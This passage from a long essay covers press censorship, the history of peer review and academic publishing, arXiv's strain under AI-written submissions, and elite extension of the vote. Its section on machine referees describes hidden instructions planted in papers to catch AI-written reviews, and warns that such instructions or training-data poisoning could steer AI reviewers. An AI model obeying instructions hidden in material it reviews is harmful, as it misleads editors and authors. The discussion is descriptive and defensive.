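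Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to measure this in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. The median published scholar at an Italian university or academy had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, counting later editions. In their model, each generation draws its ideas from the books the previous one left. Censors remove some unorthodox books, so the next generation has fewer to learn from, and more of its talented people choose safe subjects. In the model, suppressing 18 per cent of unorthodox books was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52 to 29 per cent.

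They estimate that without censorship, output per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher on a logarithmic scale that reduces the weight of the most prolific authors. About half of the loss came from people moving to safer work. These figures are only as reliable as the model used to estimate what would have happened in Italy without censors. But they fit what happened in Venice, and falling incomes explain much less of the decline.

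Becker and colleagues also found that German-speaking cities that printed more banned books attracted more of the period's notable people. This is weaker evidence that censorship drove such people away, because a tolerant city would attract thinkers and print banned books for the same reason.

### English licensing and the first copyright law

The English Crown controlled who could print as well as what they printed. In 1557 Queen Mary gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly and the right to search for illegal presses. In return for protection from competitors, the guild policed printing at no expense to the Crown. A decree of 1637 allowed only twenty master printers and four type founders. Limiting the number of printers can also limit what gets printed. Dittmar and Seabold found that competition among printers predicted what they printed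 in printing cities across Europe up to 1600.

Enforcement depended on the Star Chamber, a royal court that Parliament abolished in 1641 during its quarrel with Charles I. Pamphlets then multiplied, and the London bookseller George Thomason collected nearly two thousand from 1642 alone. Parliament soon disliked the results and brought licensing back in 1643. John Milton attacked it the next year in *Areopagitica*. After the monarchy returned, an Act of 1662 restored much of the old system. The Act also recognised other licensers, and historians propose the Royal Society's power to approve its own publications as one forerunner of refereeing.

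The Act needed regular renewal, and in 1695 the House of Commons let it lapse. Members' stated objections were mostly to the guild's monopoly, delays at the customs house and the system's failure to stop bad books. They said little about freedom of expression. Several attempts to replace the Act failed, and governments turned to prosecuting authors and printers for seditious libel after publication. From 1712 they also taxed newspapers.

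Copyright came out of the collapse of licensing. The Stationers had lost the legal backing for their register and spent years asking Parliament to restore licensing. When that failed, they asked for protection on behalf of authors. The statute of 1710 gave the author of a new book, or whoever had bought the rights, fourteen years of exclusive printing, and another fourteen if the author was still alive. Booksellers argued in court that the right should last for ever, until the House of Lords rejected the claim in 1774. Printers in Dublin, where the statute did not apply, went on reprinting London books legally.

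The English record supports Farrell and colleagues' claim that countervailing institutions took concerted effort to build. But much of that effort came from a guild defending its income and ministers defending themselves, and the public benefited partly by accident. England had no copyright law until more than two centuries after William Caxton set up its first press in 1476.

### Was there an Ottoman ban?

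Historians have not found the text of either of the two decrees that are said to have banned printing in the Ottoman Empire. Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned it on pain of death in the 1480s and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. If true, this would be the best example of a state keeping the press out. Kathryn Schwartz, who examined the story in 2017, traced it to European writers, including the French traveller André Thevet, who published his version in 1584, about a century after Bayezid's supposed ban.

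Other facts make a general ban unlikely. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul by about 1500, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected merchants who imported books printed in Arabic script. Any ban would therefore have applied only to Muslims or to printing in Arabic script.

In 1727 Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, received Sultan Ahmed III's permission to print in Ottoman Turkish. The permission covered dictionaries, history and science but excluded religious works. He published seventeen titles, and many copies were still unsold when he died.

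Some historians attribute the delay to copyists protecting their living. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and that cheap books would have weakened those scholars. Others think there was little demand for printing, since few people read, copyists worked cheaply, and joined-up Arabic letters require several hundred pieces of type. Müteferrika's unsold books are weak evidence of low demand, because his permission excluded the religious books most likely to sell. Without the decrees, nobody can say how much of the delay was due to control.

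### Printing under the Chinese state

The Chinese state printed books. Craftsmen in China were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the eighth century, and between 932 and 953 the government printed an official edition of the Confucian classics. Candidates for government posts had to master these books for their examinations, so as copies became cheaper, more people were trained in the state's doctrine. Movable type appeared in the 1040s, but blocks better suited a script with thousands of characters. Publishers could also store the blocks and print a few copies whenever buyers appeared.

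Emperors restricted particular subjects. The Song dynasty (960–1279) forbade private printers to issue calendars, which were an imperial privilege, or works on frontier defence that might reach enemies. A carver needed only wood and a knife, so officials could not control the trade by counting presses and relied mainly on punishing people afterwards. In the 1770s and 1780s, the Qianlong emperor's officials collected books for an imperial library and used the search to destroy more than two thousand titles they considered disloyal. Melanie Meng Xue, cited by Becker and colleagues, finds that persecution of intellectuals in that century had long-lasting effects on literacy.

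China had printing for about a thousand years without anything like the Reformation. The comparison with Europe is loose because Chinese printers used woodblocks rather than presses. Still, both methods made books cheaper and more plentiful, and the political results differed so much that they must have depended heavily on who was printing and why people read.

### Regulating effects and not the machine

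Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American communications regulator, argues in Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) that Pope Leo X could not control the presses because anyone could copy Gutenberg's design, so he tried to control their output instead. Open-source AI, Wheeler says, has likewise spread beyond the laboratory. He concludes that governments should leave the technology alone and supervise its effects, from old abuses such as fraud to harms nobody has yet foreseen, with new expert agencies that can keep up with the technology.

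Printing was less open than this suggests. Dittmar counts 40 of the 100 largest European cities without a press in 1500, although Wheeler says that every major one had a press within fifty years. The method was a trade secret and the equipment was expensive, so rulers could have restricted the press for a time, but they did not try. England later did restrict it by limiting printers and type founders, with some success while the Star Chamber lasted. The history shows that controlling a technology is most likely to work while few people have the skill and equipment, not that it is impossible. For AI, that would favour focusing on the few companies able to build the largest systems. It is less useful for a model that anyone can download, since copying a file is far easier than casting type.

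Leo's order is also an odd model for regulating effects, because it required advance approval for every book, harmful or not. Libel law and copyright, which deal with particular wrongs after publication, are much closer to what Wheeler wants, and they lasted longer.

### Civil war and new kinds of state

Samuel Hammond, an economist, takes a darker view in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). In the first part, he argues that cheap print let English dissenters find one another and organise against the Church, which led to civil war and the execution of a king. In the third part, he adds that print later drove the consolidation of the modern nation-state, and he expects AI to be at least as destabilising. He argues that institutions are built around how hard it is to find people, bargain with them and check on them, and that they stop working when this changes sharply.

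The first half of this claim has some support. Dittmar notes that print was critical to the spread of the Reformation, and that the religious wars that followed ruined printing cities in Germany and the Netherlands. But Hammond oversimplifies the English case. He dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, the year Parliament restored them. They collapsed in 1641, after a political crisis over money, religion and a war with Scotland had already begun. That crisis caused the collapse, and the uncontrolled press then made it worse.

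The link from print to the nation-state is weaker still. Palmer describes kings slowly centralising power throughout the Middle Ages, and getting better at collecting taxes, before Gutenberg was born. China's experience also counts against a general rule linking the two.

Another difficulty is that Hammond thinks print strengthened central governments, but in his default scenario AI weakens them, as agencies fall behind and private companies and gated cities take over security, schooling and law. The analogy with print is therefore at most a reason to expect a large upheaval. The claim that AI would weaken governments has to rest on his argument about costs, which needs evidence about AI itself.

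### Twenty generations of information revolutions

Palmer's own argument about AI is more hopeful. In *We are an information revolution species*, an essay for a collection published by Microsoft, Palmer (2023) treats printing as one in a long series of changes that includes pamphlet networks, the telegraph, radio and television. Print itself came in stages, with bulky Bibles in 1450, pocket books forty years later and networks of pamphlet sellers twenty years after that. Each time, people feared false news and learned to recognise it. Palmer concludes that the dangers of systems like ChatGPT come from the choices people make about them, such as whether displaced workers get support and who profits from copyright.

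A series of cases is better evidence than one, and it fits the differences between Venice, Spain and China. But "we learned" covers nearly 250 years, from Gutenberg's press to the end of English licensing, and many people died in religious wars during that time. Palmer expects the AI revolution to be faster, which leaves less time for learning. People now know about safety nets, but that helps only if governments provide them in time. The claim that no danger lies in the technology also implies that every consequence is contingent, but Qadri and colleagues give at least one, the loss of sources, that may be built into how language models work.

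Palmer told Tyler Cowen in an interview that censors seldom build new institutions when they can reuse old ones. Several countries set up film censorship to keep swear words out of the first talking pictures, and officials later used the same system against discussion of communism. The people running a system can also soften it. Many French censors in the eighteenth century were young men with literary ambitions who sympathised with the new ideas, and when Rome ordered a public burning of the *Encyclopédie*, officials in Paris set the volumes aside and burned religious pamphlets instead. Anyone designing a licence for AI models has to consider who will hold the power to refuse one in twenty years, and what else they might want to refuse.

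## Who designed academic publishing, and can anyone change it?

Henry Oldenburg, a German diplomat living in London, published the first issue of the *Philosophical Transactions* on 6 March 1665. He was a secretary of the Royal Society, which natural philosophers had founded five years earlier, but he ran the journal as a private business. Researchers now publish in tens of thousands of journals. Most of these use peer review, in which other experts read a paper and advise the editor whether to accept it. No single person or body invented peer review, though people often credit Oldenburg with it.

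### Refereeing before peer review

*The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) traces the mistake to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, which jumped from the early Royal Society to the twentieth century. Oldenburg rarely asked anyone else's opinion. He had to hunt for material to fill each issue, and he printed whatever interested him, including his own letters.

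Refereeing grew out of attempts to avoid embarrassment. In 1751 the apothecary John Hill, whom the Royal Society had declined to elect, published a mocking review of its journal. He especially mocked a 1703 paper on how hunters in Ceylon caught waterfowl by wading up to the neck with a clay pot over the head. The Society didn't yet run the journal but was blamed for it, so it took over in 1752. A committee voted on papers by secret ballot and without discussion, so critics couldn't hold any one person responsible. Until 1957 the journal carried a notice that the Society did not answer for the facts or reasoning in its papers.

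The Society introduced written referee reports in 1832. The Cambridge polymath William Whewell had proposed publishing them because he thought they would start good discussions, but the Society printed only a few favourable ones and then kept the rest confidential. Referees made some bad mistakes, including rejecting an 1845 paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's theory of gases. It stayed in the archive until the physicist Lord Rayleigh had it printed 47 years later. By the 1890s printing costs were rising, and referees also had to say whether an author could manage with fewer illustrations. In 1902 a member of the Society's council called refereeing an anachronism.

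Editors at most commercial journals relied on their own judgement instead of referees. *In referees we trust?* (Physics Today, 2017), by the historian Melinda Baldwin, gives an example. In 1936 the editor of *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein a critical referee's report on a paper he had submitted, which denied that gravitational waves exist. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the paper to specialists, and he never submitted a research article there again. The referee was right, and Einstein had reversed his conclusion by the time the paper came out elsewhere. But his surprise at the review was reasonable, since the journal had recently printed another provocative paper of his without consulting a referee.

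### Did the Inquisition invent it?

Ada Palmer, a historian of censorship, proposes a different origin for peer review in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. After Galileo's trial, inquisitors in Rome decided they had a duty to check whether the books they judged were true. They repeated the mechanical experiments in their own laboratory, and some went home at night to write scientific treatises. Palmer, who credits this research to Daniele Macuglia, says the inquisitors effectively invented peer review.

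This description of what the inquisitors did fits replication, the repeating of someone else's experiment, better than refereeing. Referees rarely repeat experiments and instead read a paper and judge whether it is convincing. The inquisitors did check work before readers could rely on it, but Palmer offers no evidence that anyone in London copied them, and the Royal Society had its own reasons for each change it made.

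The historian Mario Biagioli has suggested a more direct link between censorship and refereeing. The Crown let the Royal Society license books, which Biagioli thinks gave the Society a way to define the science it approved of. Moxham and Fyfe find the licensing too casual to support much of this. Between 1665 and 1708 the Society licensed about fifty books and every issue of the *Transactions*, and its records show only one refusal. When Robert Hooke wouldn't cut the speculative parts of his *Micrographia*, the Society licensed it but made him add a disclaimer.

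### Public money and private publishers

The phrase "peer review" came from outside journals. In the 1960s it mostly meant committees that judged grant applications or doctors' work, and journal editors adopted it in the 1970s. By then politicians were asking what taxpayers got for their spending on science. In March 1975 the American senator William Proxmire began giving a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful projects. One of the first went to research, funded by the National Science Foundation, on why humans, rats and monkeys clench their jaws.

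A congressman, John Conlan, demanded the foundation's referee reports along with the referees' names. After six days of hearings that July, the foundation agreed to show applicants their full reports and to give referees' opinions more weight, but it kept the names secret. Physics Today presents peer review as a compromise between legislators, who wanted scientists to account for the money, and scientists, who wanted experts to make the decisions. That explains a good deal about the United States, but it can't be the whole explanation, because *Nature*, a British journal, had made refereeing standard in 1973, when a new editor wanted to answer complaints of cronyism.

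Public money also created a market for journals. Learned societies had often lost money on theirs, but after 1945 governments paid for far more research and university libraries had budgets to buy the results. Robert Maxwell, who took control of Pergamon Press in 1951, understood that a library can't replace one journal with another, because each prints different papers. He kept founding journals for new specialities, and Pergamon's list grew from about 40 in 1959 to 150 in 1965. Vincent Larivière and two colleagues later found that the five largest companies published about a fifth of the world's papers in science and medicine in 1973 and more than half by 2013.

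Hiring committees then needed a quick way to compare candidates from hundreds of specialities, so they used the impact factor, the average number of citations in a year to the papers a journal published in the previous two years. Eugene Garfield had devised it to help choose which journals to include in an index. Its use in hiring made the name of the journal matter more to an author than who read the paper.

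### Why nobody leaves first

Researchers constantly complain about this system. They write and review the papers for free, and their universities then pay to read them. They stay because a paper's value to their careers depends on where other researchers publish, as a simple model shows.

Suppose a field has 100 authors and one established journal. A paper earns its author a tenth of a point for each of the 100 who publish in the same journal, because employers recognize the journals everyone uses. A new journal opens that is cheaper, faster and free to read, and these advantages earn a paper published there two extra points.

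| Authors at the new journal | Value of a paper in the old journal | Value of a paper in the new journal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 |
| 60 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 0 | 12 |

If all 100 authors moved to the new journal, each would get 12 points instead of the 10 they have now. But the first author to move drops from 10 points to about 2. Even when 39 have moved, each of them would gain by going back, but once 41 have moved, the rest gain by following. The hard part is getting to 41, and halfway through the move almost everyone is worse off than at the start.

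The tipping point depends on how much employers care about prestige. If *w* is the value of publishing where everyone else does and *b* is the new journal's advantage, authors start to gain by moving once the share who have moved passes ½ − *b*/(2*w*). With *w* at 10 and *b* at 2, this threshold is 40 per cent. If employers cared less and *w* fell to 4, the threshold would be 25 per cent. If *w* fell to 2, it would be zero, and a single author could move without loss.

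Universities, publishers and referees also gain little by acting alone. A university that ignored journal names would help its young researchers only until they applied for a job somewhere else. A publisher that cut its subscription prices would attract few extra papers, because authors choose the journal and libraries pay for it. A referee who takes more trouble gets little reward, since reviewing generally doesn't count towards promotion. Kerimoğlu (2026), in *The Ghost of the Author*, adds that the same pressure affects how people write, because a young researcher who departs from the standard format of introduction, methods, results and discussion takes a career risk.

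The model is crude because real authors differ in how much they need prestige, and a tenured professor can experiment with less risk. But it helps explain which reforms have worked.

### Reforms that let authors stay, and reforms that ask them to leave

Preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, avoid the problem because an author can post one and still send it to an established journal, without giving up any prestige. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv, now the largest preprint server, in 1991. Darwin Fu and Jacob Hughey found in 2019 that biology papers with a preprint received 36 per cent more citations than those without one, though authors may post their better work. Liam Brierley and colleagues compared preprints from early in the Covid pandemic with their journal versions, and found that the main conclusion changed substantially in about 17 per cent of abstracts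 on Covid and 7 per cent of others.

So preprints made research available sooner, and journals often changed less than one might expect, but preprints did not replace journals. According to Physics Today, physicists may regard a paper that appears only on arXiv as somewhat questionable. However, Grigori Perelman, who wasn't looking for a job, proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, in papers he posted on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never sent to a journal.

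Open access, which lets anyone read a paper for free, has made the most progress where funders enforced it. In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health asked the researchers it funded to deposit copies of their papers in a public archive, but at first only about 4 per cent did. Congress made this compulsory in 2008, and in 2013 the agency began withholding grant money from researchers who didn't comply. By 2018, Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto had found that close to 90 per cent of the agency's papers were free to read, with much lower rates at funders that checked less. Researchers could also comply while still publishing in the same journals.

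Plan S, announced in 2018 by a group of mostly European funders, went further by requiring papers from their grants to be free to read as soon as they were published. The rule took effect in 2021. More than a thousand researchers signed a letter objecting that it would shut them out of leading journals while competitors elsewhere could still publish there. These researchers correspond to the 20 authors in the model who get 4 points while the other 80 get 8. To ease the change, the funders let subscription journals take part if they raised their share of open-access papers every year. Of 2,326 journals that signed up, 68 per cent missed their targets for 2022 and about 1 per cent became fully open.

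Many open journals charge authors a fee for each accepted paper, commonly a few thousand dollars. The fees let readers access papers for free, but they make it harder for authors without grants to publish. They also give publishers a financial incentive to accept more papers. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that one publisher retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023. That publisher was Hindawi, which relied on author fees.

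Assessment reform is meant to lower *w* directly. In the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, drawn up in 2012, journal editors and publishers asked employers to stop judging researchers by impact factors. Thousands of organisations have signed it, but signing requires little of them. When Erin McKiernan and colleagues read the promotion rules of 129 American and Canadian universities a few years later, the rules at 40 per cent of the research-intensive universities still mentioned the impact factor, and most of those encouraged its use.

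Editors have had more success by leaving together. In 2023 more than forty editors of *NeuroImage* resigned because its owner, Elsevier, would not reduce its $3,450 publication fee, and they started a rival, *Imaging Neuroscience*. Authors in the field knew the editors and could follow them. An editorial board can solve a coordination problem that a journal's authors can't, because it takes a good part of the journal's reputation with it when it leaves. But this tactic works one journal at a time, and the publisher keeps the old title and can appoint a new board.

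Nobody runs academic publishing, but several bodies control something that authors need, such as grants or a respected editorial board. Attempts to change the system have worked when one of these bodies used that power and authors didn't have to give up prestige on their own.

### More papers than moderators can read

Before AI, writing a paper took long enough that few people could submit many. arXiv depended on this limit, though nobody had planned it as a safeguard. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that volunteer moderators used to step in only when someone went well above the practical limit, and that this limit is now in doubt. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Between 150 and 300 volunteers have to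 look at them, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints*.

Moderators complained of thin papers on narrow subjects, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. Gault (2026) lists arXiv's first restrictions. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and opinion papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one; previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the ban requires incontrovertible evidence, such as citations of papers that don't exist. A careful cheat can remove those, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes doubts that arXiv's staff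 could apply the rule at that scale.

On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that it received a record 42,152 papers that month. The record is weak evidence that the cap failed, because October has one more day than September and submissions per day rose only 1 per cent, from about 1,345 to 1,360, after growing by half over the previous year. One month of data can't show whether the cap caused that slowdown.

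The Russian news site The Insider notes that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns, because a paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Five co-authors can therefore submit ten papers a month. And if growth comes from many people who each write a little more, limiting the most prolific writers won't stop it. At two papers each, about 21,000 people would have been enough to submit October's total.

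The cap, which Boboris calls a stopgap, may still achieve what arXiv wanted from it. In a statement quoted by Gault, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other authors' papers by days or weeks. A limit per person can divide that time more fairly even if total submissions keep rising.

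Other servers have made their own rules. Philip Cohen (2026), the director of the social science server SocArXiv, describes its pause of about three months on most papers about AI, partly to encourage authors to post them elsewhere. If every server did the same, authors would have no server to post those papers on, but nobody can order every server to do so. Xataka concludes that governing the system is impossible because it has no central structure. That is fair for the system as a whole but too pessimistic about individual servers, since arXiv changed its rules for the whole world in a day.

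Some mathematicians want a separate place for machine-made work. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* describes Hexagon, a new site for AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people have yet to check and understand. The broadcaster quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who objects that such papers can explain things badly. His further point, that people need to understand a result as well as know it is correct, resembles Plato's complaint about writing.

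### Machines as referees

Journals face the same pressure. At *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, submissions rose 42 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, giving unpaid reviewers more to read. The journal's editors ran 6,957 submissions through a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. Shy Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that papers with more AI text were harder to read and that editors rejected them more often. This doesn't prove that AI made the papers worse, since weaker writers may use it more.

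Peer review is under the most strain at AI conferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) points out that graduate students and other junior researchers do much of this work without pay, so the temptation to automate it is strong.

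Many reviewers already use AI to write their reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews (2026)* cites an analysis of reviews for another large AI conference, which judged 21 per cent to be entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. Banning the practice is difficult but possible. The International Conference on Machine Learning required authors to review other people's papers in order to submit their own. The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any AI system to put certain phrases in its review. They caught about 2 per cent of these authors and rejected their papers. Reviewers who noticed the phrases and removed them would not have been caught.

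By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI reviewed papers better than people did, which made a ban less sensible. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) adds that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in most cases without knowing which was which. An AI judge also preferred them, but this is weaker evidence because it may be biased toward prose like its own.

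King and Worthington cite two other comparisons, which had conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. The main strength of King and Worthington's test is the quality of its human reviews, which are presumably better than ordinary ones.

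AI referees also create a new weakness. Human referees disagree a lot, which is unfair to individual authors but means that no single trick works on all of them. If thousands of journals relied on the same few models, a hidden instruction that fooled one model could work at every journal using it. *When AI reviews science (2026)* describes further attacks, including ones that corrupt a model's training data long before it is given a paper to review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence cautiously added one clearly labelled AI review to the human ones for each of 22,977 papers.

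### Journals built around AI

In April 2026, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a more thorough change in *The editor's signature*. Floridi estimates that authors spend fifteen to eighteen hours on formatting and web forms for every paper they publish. Most of that figure comes from a survey of 372 researchers, who reported a median of fourteen hours on formatting alone. "No one intended this", Floridi writes. Publishers added each requirement for a sensible reason, such as detecting plagiarism or declaring conflicts of interest, and seldom removed any.

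Floridi thinks that AI tools alone won't fix this, because publishers who can collect a form at no cost will ask for more forms. An "AI-born" journal would redesign the process from scratch. Authors would send a manuscript in any format, and AI agents would extract the details, check images and statistics, suggest reviewers and draft the decision letter. People would still judge the paper, and a named editor would sign to accept responsibility for publishing it. Floridi regards this signature as the only contribution a journal makes that a machine can't.

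The history gives some support to that. The Royal Society took over the *Transactions* because readers wanted somebody to be responsible for it, though for two centuries afterwards the Society denied responsibility for the contents. The plan also handles the coordination problem well, because Floridi invites Springer Nature to try it at an existing journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, where authors would keep whatever prestige the journal has.

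The weak point of an AI-born journal is the number of submissions it could attract. Floridi counts the hours spent on formatting as pure waste, and for an honest author they are. But they also make it tiresome to submit a bad paper to ten journals in turn, and arXiv's experience suggests that submissions can rise when that sort of effort disappears. The editor would still have to read and sign each decision. Floridi would judge the journal by the time it takes from authors, editors and reviewers, the length of its queue and the integrity of what it prints. He doesn't include the number of submissions, which a publisher running the trial would need to track from the first day.

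## Did people steer the rise of democracy, and does it depend on conditions AI removes?

Farrell and colleagues group representative democracy with writing, print and journals because voting condenses the scattered opinions of millions of people into a decision. Henry Farrell goes further in *Henry Farrell on Democracy as a Problem-Solving Mechanism*, a Preposterous Universe podcast interview that draws on work with Cosma Shalizi. He argues that democracies solve political problems better than other systems do because they work from the bottom up and by experiment.

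### What the rowers knew

In 483 BC the Athenian state received a windfall from its silver mines at Laurion. One proposal was to give every citizen ten drachmas, perhaps a month's wages for a working man. The politician Themistocles asked the Assembly, a meeting open to all citizens, to spend the money on two hundred warships instead, and it agreed. The historian Josiah Ober argues in *Learning from Athens* that the Assembly was well placed to judge this plan, because the warships would need tens of thousands of rowers and the men who would have to row were there to vote.

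Three years later the Persians invaded. The oracle at Delphi had told the Athenians that a wooden wall would hold, and that "divine Salamis", an island near the city, would bring death to women's sons. Some older citizens took the wall to be a palisade around the Acropolis. Professional interpreters thought the line about Salamis foretold defeat at sea. Themistocles answered that Apollo would have called the island cruel, not divine, if Athenians were going to die there. Many of his listeners had served in the fleet and knew what it could do. They voted to fight at sea and won.

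An assembly of thousands needs somebody to set its agenda. After a revolution in 508 BC, the reformer Cleisthenes gave this job to a Council of 500, whose members came to be chosen by lot for one-year terms. He divided the citizens into ten new tribes, each combining villages from the coast, the inland farms and the city, and each tribe sent fifty men. Prasiai, a coastal village of about 700 free people, sent three. No councillor left an account of his year, so Ober reconstructs it through an imagined one. In his reconstruction, the men from Prasiai worked with potters and olive growers they had never met, and learned whom to trust on which subject.

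Athenians could also vote to send one man into exile, a practice called ostracism. Ober's *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens* compares ostracism to a prediction market that pooled citizens' guesses about which possible future was most dangerous.

Athens outdid about a thousand rival city-states, and its power grew as more citizens took part. Ober finds that other Greek democracies did much less well, so voting alone can't explain its success. Athens also had silver, which slaves mined. But the Athenian Assembly launched the disastrous invasion of Sicily in 415 BC, which Ober counts as a failure to gather the right information. In *Liberty was Born from Endless Meetings*, a review of Ober's book, Shalizi describes Ober's target as the belief that participatory democracy is useless on any scale larger than a kibbutz or a small village. The evidence is good enough to refute that belief,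 since Athens had about 30,000 citizens in a population of a quarter of a million.

Modern elections collect far less of what voters know, so most of the pooling has to happen in the arguments beforehand.

### Tocqueville on stopping and guiding

Cleisthenes designed his council, but many people have thought that nobody designed the spread of modern democracy. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat, gave the classic statement of this view in *Democracy In America* (1835), after a tour of the United States. He thought that "equality of conditions", by which he meant the levelling of fixed ranks, had been advancing for seven hundred years. French nobles had once owned the land and ruled everyone on it. Then the Church took in poor men as priests, trade made commoners rich, and kings raised commoners to weaken the nobles. Firearms made a peasant the equal of a knight, and printing and the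 post brought information to the cottage as well as the palace. Even people who fought equality had helped it along. Tocqueville concluded that the advance of equality "constantly eludes all human interference".

In the same chapter, Tocqueville writes that the movement is too strong to stop but "not yet so rapid that it cannot be guided". In the terms used for print and publishing, he thought people could not prevent democracy but urgently needed to shape it, and he expected the chance to pass. He complained that French leaders had ignored democracy while it grew and then tried to destroy it, when they should have been teaching people how to govern.

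Tocqueville counts both the absolute rule of Louis XIV and the wars that ruined the nobles as steps towards equality, so it is hard to say what would count against his history. In much of eastern Europe, lords bound peasants more tightly to the land from the sixteenth century onwards, during the period he describes. Equality also differs from democracy, since a ruler can treat all subjects alike and consult none of them. Whether anyone steered democracy itself depends on why the people who held power agreed to share it.

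### Why did elites share the vote?

Britain's Parliament, whose members already had the vote, extended it to more people in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the rich paid much of the increase. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Its model explains why the rich would give up power permanently when they could have offered money.

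In an invented country of 100 people, 80 poor people earn 25 each and 20 rich people earn 400 each. The state can tax at most 40 per cent, because above that people would move their work and property out of its reach. It shares the revenue equally, so at that rate everyone gets back 40. A revolution would destroy three-fifths of the economy and leave the poor to divide the rest. It can succeed only in a crisis, and half of all years are crisis years.

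| | Yearly income of a poor person | Yearly income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule, no transfers | 25 | 400 |
| Elite rule, transfers in crisis years only | 40 on average | 340 on average |
| Revolution | 50 | 0 |
| Votes for all | 55 | 280 |

In the model, the rich prefer to pay only during a crisis. The poor know this. They would get an average of 40 that way, compared with 50 from a revolution, so they rebel unless the rich offer something that lasts. The vote lasts because a poor majority will then set the tax every year, so democracy gives the rich a way to make a promise that people can believe.

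If *q* is the share of years with a crisis, the promise of transfers is worth 55*q* + 25(1 − *q*) a year, ignoring that people prefer money sooner. This value reaches 50 when *q* is five-sixths. Above this level the poor can enforce the payments themselves, so the rich can keep power and make the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain why Germany, which had the best-organised socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state. The example fits the model imperfectly, because German men could already vote for the national parliament, though the parliament could not choose the government.

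The theory gets some support from countries whose rulers had just seen neighbouring rulers fall. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all passed democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

A rival explanation is that one faction of the elite gives new groups the vote in the hope of winning their support. The British reform of 1867 fits this well. The Conservatives helped defeat a modest Liberal bill in 1866, then took office without a majority and passed a bolder one the next year, which roughly doubled the electorate. But the politicians also had unrest in mind, because crowds had torn down the railings of Hyde Park during a protest for reform in 1866. We can't tell from this case alone how much of the reform was due to party competition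 and how much to the threat of unrest.

*Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* raises a different problem, which is that states lacked the administration to tax the rich on this scale until after they had extended the vote. If so, temporary transfers were never a real alternative. The theory also does little to explain why women got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably mattered more in that case. Swiss men voted two to one in 1959 to keep women out of national elections, then voted to admit them in a 1971 referendum, when there was no threat of revolution.

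On either account, people made choices, but nobody chose the whole outcome. Elites could delay extending the vote, sometimes for generations, and could change how voting worked. For example, Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, which made it much harder for landlords to punish tenants for how they voted.

### Votes that people lost again

People have often had the vote taken away, which Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes cannot happen. Athens recovered from two short periods of oligarchy, in 411 and 404 BC, which Ober traces partly to the democracy's own mistakes. After Athens lost a war against Macedon in 322 BC, the Macedonian general Antipater limited full citizenship to men with at least 2,000 drachmas of property. About 9,000 qualified, and at least 12,000 lost their rights. Athenians restored the democracy several times afterwards, but it never again lasted long without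 the permission of a stronger power.

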